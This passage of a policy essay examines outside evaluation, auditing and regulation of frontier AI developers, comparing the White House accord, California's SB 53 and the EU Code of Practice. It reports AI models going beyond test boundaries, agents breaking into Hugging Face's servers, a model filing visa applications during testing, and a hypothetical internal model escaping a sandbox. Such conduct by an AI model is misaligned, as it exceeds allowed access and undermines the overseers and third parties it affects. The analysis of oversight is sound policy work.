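In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tried another kind of outside evaluation by running their alignment tests on each other's models. A rival has the skill and computing power to do this well, and it doesn't have to worry about losing a contract.

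According to VentureBeat, the tests put models in difficult simulated situations, often over long conversations, and the reasoning models generally held up well against jailbreaks. OpenAI's o3 came out better aligned than Claude. Anthropic explained that no single team can explore all the ways to design such scenarios. This is the best argument for the exercise, because a company that trains and tests with the same ideas is likely to have the same blind spots in both.

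Anthropic's willingness to publish a result that favoured its competitor is a good sign, but rivals are not neutral evaluators. Each may be gentle in the hope that the other will be gentle in return, and both benefit when the public thinks AI is safe. The exercise also tested only models, so it would have revealed nothing about how either company runs its tests, responds to alerts or decides whether to release a model.

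### Whether the evaluators are good enough

Some critics doubt the evaluators as well as the terms, partly because there are too few evaluators. One of them, METR, wrote the Frontier Risk Report, took part in the inquiry at OpenAI, has six people inside Anthropic, is investigating Anthropic's four break-ins, and plans two assessments at OpenAI. If METR has a blind spot, it will now affect the outside evidence about both companies, and readers may mistake agreement between its reports for independent confirmation.

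The field is growing, and Anthropic's choice of SecureBio and Accenture brings in people with different training. But it takes time to learn how evaluations of frontier models go wrong, and a large consulting firm cannot speed this up by assigning more staff.

A related objection is that evaluators and developers belong to the same small professional network. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI. Apollo has done research with OpenAI on training models not to scheme, and will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert their safeguards. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused. People in such networks tend to share assumptions about which risks are serious, and may be reluctant to embarrass someone they expect to work with again.

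The usual reply to concerns about evaluators' ties to developers is that nobody else knows enough to do the work. Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed that scientific review panels exclude anyone who had worked with the developer in the previous five years. Applied to outside evaluators, that rule would exclude both METR and Apollo at OpenAI. The alternative is to manage the conflicts openly. METR and Transluce are taking no payment for their assessments at OpenAI, and Transluce will record its working conditions in its final report according to a published standard. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors cover cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no shares in the company.

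The evaluators' conduct is more persuasive than any of these rules. METR disputed Anthropic's view of its own threshold, and Apollo has criticised OpenAI while working inside it. Evaluators who only wanted to stay on good terms with the developers would have kept quiet. These cases don't prove that evaluators never soften a finding, and METR has admitted that it sometimes leaves one out.

The evaluators' methods are the hardest problem. METR wrote in 2025 that testing capabilities before release was not enough by itself to manage the risks, and a year later it could not get a usable time horizon for Sol. Outside tests can also be dangerous. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries in tests by two of its outside partners.

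Developers' own evaluations share most of these weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic use many of the same methods and have had worse accidents with them. Embedded evaluators may also rely less on tests, because they don't need a reliable capability score to read monitoring records and ask why staff let a run continue. But nobody has done much of this work yet, and an evaluator who is good at designing tests may not be good at investigating a company.

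### From invitations to audits

Other industries do not rely on companies to invite such checks. Casper and the other Belfer researchers compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that AI needs similar formal arrangements for access, for the company's response, and for checking afterwards that it has fixed the problem. None of the four arrangements in the table includes that follow-up check. METR can report a fault in a company's procedures but has no right to return six months later to see whether the fault remains.

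In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and many co-authors made a more detailed proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Outside auditors with deep and secure access to private information would verify developers' claims and judge their practices against standards. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell a light audit from a thorough one. The lowest is an audit of particular systems over a limited time, and the highest is continuous checking that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive its auditors.

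Such a scale would make it harder to present a six-week pilot as full oversight. OpenAI's embedded assessments seem closer to the bottom than the top, because OpenAI chooses the models, approves the evaluators and decides on requests for more access. METR's arrangement with Anthropic ranks higher, but it still depends on Anthropic's honesty about what there is to see. An auditor at the highest level would need some way to discover models, training runs or records that the company had never mentioned.

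## The White House accord, California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice

A government can give outsiders a right to check a developer's work that does not depend on an invitation. Three sets of rules now apply to frontier developers in the United States and Europe. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI, is a pledge that six companies signed in September 2026. SB 53, or the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law that took effect in January 2026. The EU's Code of Practice explains in detail how developers of the most capable models can comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Companies choose whether to sign the Code, but the AI Act binds them either way. (Meta declined to sign in 2025.)

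The table compares the accord, the text of SB 53 and the Code's chapter on safety and security. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of SB 53.

| | White House accord | SB 53 | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a developer must test | Capabilities and alignment, in training and in use | Whatever its own published framework promises | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation |
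| What it must publish | A roadmap for technical controls | Its framework, and a report with each new model | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| What it must report after an incident | Nothing under the accord itself | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
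| What it must submit to outsiders | Its controls, to an auditor or evaluator it chooses | Summaries of risks from internal use, to the state | Its full model reports, to the EU's AI Office; most new models, to independent evaluators |
| Who enforces it | Nobody | California's attorney general | The European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

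### The accord and its deadlines

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee them all. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

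The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies (with SpaceX now in xAI's place) agreed to some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

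The first board review will have little to examine because of these dates. The standards may come into force on the day the committee meets, and an auditor hired on 31 December will have had a month. The companies set no date for the end of the audit, so the auditor need not have finished, or even started, by then. The accord also leaves open what an auditor may see, how independent of the company it must be, what it must make public, and what happens if it finds that the controls don't work. Each company writes its own minimum standards. A company could therefore meet every deadline while the public learns only that it has an auditor and a roadmap.

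The accord's strength is its scope. It covers models during training as well as after release, and it commits companies to ensuring that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Keeping that promise would have prevented most of the harm in the summer's break-ins.

The Super Intelligence Force, the federal body that follows up the accord, has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). In October, after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, it still told companies to report and fix such behaviour immediately (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but did not specify a penalty. Without legal authority, it is hard to see what penalty they could impose apart from political pressure or the loss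 of government business.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the task force's leaders is to build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The 120 days end on 12 February 2027. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting. Its chair, Jay Clayton, may instead let the industry set up its own body for safety standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

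### SB 53 in its first year

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, but it does not specify which tests they must run. A large developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* summarises the definition of catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, crimes a model commits autonomously, or loss of control.

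SB 53 turns a company's own promises into legal duties, which is an improvement over the accord. A developer can face a fine for ignoring its published plan or for making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the act as an attempt to convert years of voluntary commitments into public accountability.

The state has few ways of finding out whether a company follows its plan. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the act provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the act "merely provides disclosure of intentions". SB 1047, an earlier bill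 that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

The public will not see the incident reports either. They are exempt from California's public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), though the state may share them with the legislature and the federal government. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, must publish an annual summary without names.

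SB 53 protects whistleblowers who work on safety only when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not protect employees who take a concern to an outside evaluator such as METR, which was the kind of communication at issue in OpenAI's dismissals in October.

The best-known alleged breach dates from February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as having High capability for cyberattacks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by not applying the safeguards against misalignment that its own framework appeared to require for such a model. OpenAI denied any breach. It said that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were meant for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Rules that a company writes for itself are hard to enforce when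 the wording is ambiguous, because the company can argue for the reading that suits it.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, mention no penalty in their summary of the act's first year. They defend its design. In their view, the companies hold most of the expertise, so the state should trust them to design their own practices, make them disclose the evidence, and give public bodies the power to verify it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. But the report also concedes that California still needs better capacity for evaluation and must ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. That concession matters a great deal, because without verification the state is left with trust. (One of the authors has since joined Anthropic, and another now works for the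 state office that receives the incident reports.)

### OpenAI's compliance document

The commitments in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework are enforceable. OpenAI (2026) published the framework on 28 May to explain how its practices meet SB 53 and the EU Code. The company kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

OpenAI's promise to halt development of a model that reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks, the rule at issue with Astra in August, is in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI names the new document, not the older one, as its framework under SB 53. The new document describes the same level of ability as "Tier 3". In it, OpenAI commits to not deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but does not promise to halt development. California would therefore probably find the promise to halt harder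 to enforce, though it could still act if OpenAI had made the promise misleadingly.

Models used inside the company are another weak point. SB 53 requires a framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The document OpenAI designated for legal purposes covers internal models only "in some cases", and only for that one risk. The act would cover an internal model that was obedient but extremely good at hacking, while OpenAI's document might not. OpenAI could answer that its Preparedness Framework covers such a model, but that again relies on a document it has not designated for legal purposes.

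There is a similar gap between the two definitions of severe harm. The act counts serious injuries to more than 50 people, while OpenAI mentions more than 50 deaths. OpenAI gives its figure as an example, so the difference may be loose drafting. OpenAI also writes that it "may" seek input from outside experts, which does not commit it to doing so.

This doesn't prove that OpenAI behaves worse than its older promises. A lawyer would advise any company to promise only what it is sure to deliver. But SB 53 gives every developer a reason to follow that advice. If one company promises to stop training when a test score passes 60 per cent, and another promises to take "appropriate measures", only the first can clearly break its word. By making published commitments binding, the law may therefore make them vaguer.

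### What the EU can demand

The EU asks more of developers and can impose heavier penalties. Under the Code, a signatory must assess the four risks in the table before it puts a new model on the EU market, and write a report for the AI Office explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. The office receives the report without the redactions a company makes for the public. A company acting in good faith can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

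The Code also calls for independent outside evaluation of each of these risks. A company can skip it if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the company looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. Both exceptions seem reasonable, but the developer makes the initial judgement about whether its model is similarly safe, and so few evaluators are available that the second exception could become common. The Code is still the only one of the three regimes that calls for outsiders to test the model itself. The accord's auditors check whether a company's controls work, and SB 53 only requires the company to disclose how far it used outside evaluators.

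The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their availability and impose fines, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

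In October the Commission confirmed that it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the AI Office did this after it judged the documents the companies had volunteered to be insufficient. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Unlike the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, a regulator has the power to ask why staff let the test continue on 27 June and to fine a company that gives false or incomplete answers.

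Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the break-ins, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. One difficulty is that the act regulates models that companies put on the EU market, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model. The Commission has a stronger case over the few that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The act's preamble exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission could argue that a process that reaches someone else's servers is no longer purely internal.

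OpenAI sent the EU a serious incident report that the act may not have required, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026). The company deserves some credit for sending it, but the report is therefore not evidence that the legal duty works. By late November, the enforcement news in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) was still about questions to the two companies, and campaigners were urging European leaders to back full enforcement.

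### A dangerous skill in an internal model

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a developer tests a model that only its own staff use. The model finds and exploits previously unknown flaws in several well-defended systems inside a sealed sandbox. The developer has signed the accord and the EU Code, and SB 53 applies to it. Who must the developer tell, and when?

Under the accord, knowledge of the result stays inside the company. The internal safety team should learn of it and the board committee should eventually receive a report, but the accord sets no deadline for either. The outside auditor assesses whether the controls work and has no stated right to be told about each finding. The task force's October demand concerned rogue behaviour, and this model has done only what its testers asked. A separate executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government 30 days' access before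 a release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), but this developer is not planning a release.

Under SB 53, discovering a dangerous skill is not a "critical safety incident", so the 15-day limit does not apply. An analysis for the California Assembly lists the four kinds of incident: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. However, every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. If its last summary went out on 28 February, the state might not learn about the skill until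 the end of May.

Under the EU rules, the developer does not have to report the model's hacking skill while the model stays inside the company. If it plans to sell the model in the EU, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the training will exceed a set amount of computing, regardless of how well the model can hack. The skill would appear in the report due when the model goes on sale. The AI Office could ask about it earlier, but it would first have to suspect that the model had the skill.

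The earliest notice that a developer must give any government could therefore come three months after the test, in a summary required by state law. In August, OpenAI voluntarily told the US government about Astra's possible Critical abilities, and the same disclosure would still be voluntary today.

Now suppose that on 10 March the model escapes and breaks into another company's servers, as happened at Hugging Face in July. It copies some files, and nobody is hurt. If the AI Act applies, the Code gives the developer five days from learning of its model's involvement to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A developer that learned of it the same day would have to tell the AI Office by 15 March. The task force would want prompt notice but has set no number of days. California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, might have no right to a report. With no death or injury and damage far below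 $1 billion, the break-in would meet the state's definition of an incident only if the model deceived its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk.

### Whether to write the methods into law

The main argument against stricter rules is that evaluation methods are too immature. Singer and colleagues share the worry that early rules could entrench ineffective policies, and the history of these tests supports it. A law passed in 2025 might have capped every model's time horizon, but a year later METR could not measure GPT-5.6 Sol's. A law requiring a fixed set of alignment tests would have given developers a reason to train on them. Companies would still have to pay for the outdated tests, and might cite a pass as proof of safety.

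This is a good argument against setting pass marks in a statute, but it has little force against the existing rules, because neither SB 53 nor the Code requires a particular test. SB 53 lets the developer choose, and the Code asks for state-of-the-art methods, which change as the science advances. Some duties hardly depend on the science of evaluation. Developers don't need better benchmarks to report a break-in within five days, keep records that an auditor can inspect, or tell a regulator that staff overrode a warning.

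Supporters of mandatory rules argue that companies won't keep a voluntary promise when doing so means losing their lead. Anthropic has already loosened some of its promises, and OpenAI's policy allows it to loosen its own when a rival has weaker protections. The accord eases this pressure a little, because six competitors accepted the same commitments. But they can't easily check whether the others comply, and a company that suspects its rivals of cutting corners has a reason to do the same. The accord also doesn't cover developers that didn't join it, including those in China.

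The defenders' best reply is that companies have held back voluntarily, as Anthropic did when it postponed its next training run in November. Competition does not always prevent restraint, but we cannot infer from that delay what Anthropic would do if it were six weeks behind instead of near the front.

A legal duty changes a company's calculation only if the likely penalty is large enough. Take a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion that would gain $100 million by skipping a month of required safety work. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is about 26 minutes of its revenue, so a single fine would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught. The EU's maximum would be $600 million. Skipping the work would then lose money on average if the chance of paying the full fine were above one in six. (This leaves out damage to the company's reputation, private lawsuits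 and the threat of a recall, any of which might matter more than the fine.)

The chance of getting caught depends on what the regulator can see, and it currently sees least of models that are unreleased or running without their public safeguards, which is where the summer's break-ins began. A modest rule would help by requiring a developer to tell a regulator within days if a model crosses the developer's own danger threshold in its own tests, whether or not it plans to release the model. The developer would still choose the test and the threshold, which would avoid fixing a testing method in law. It might respond by raising the threshold, so the regulator would also need the power to ask why.
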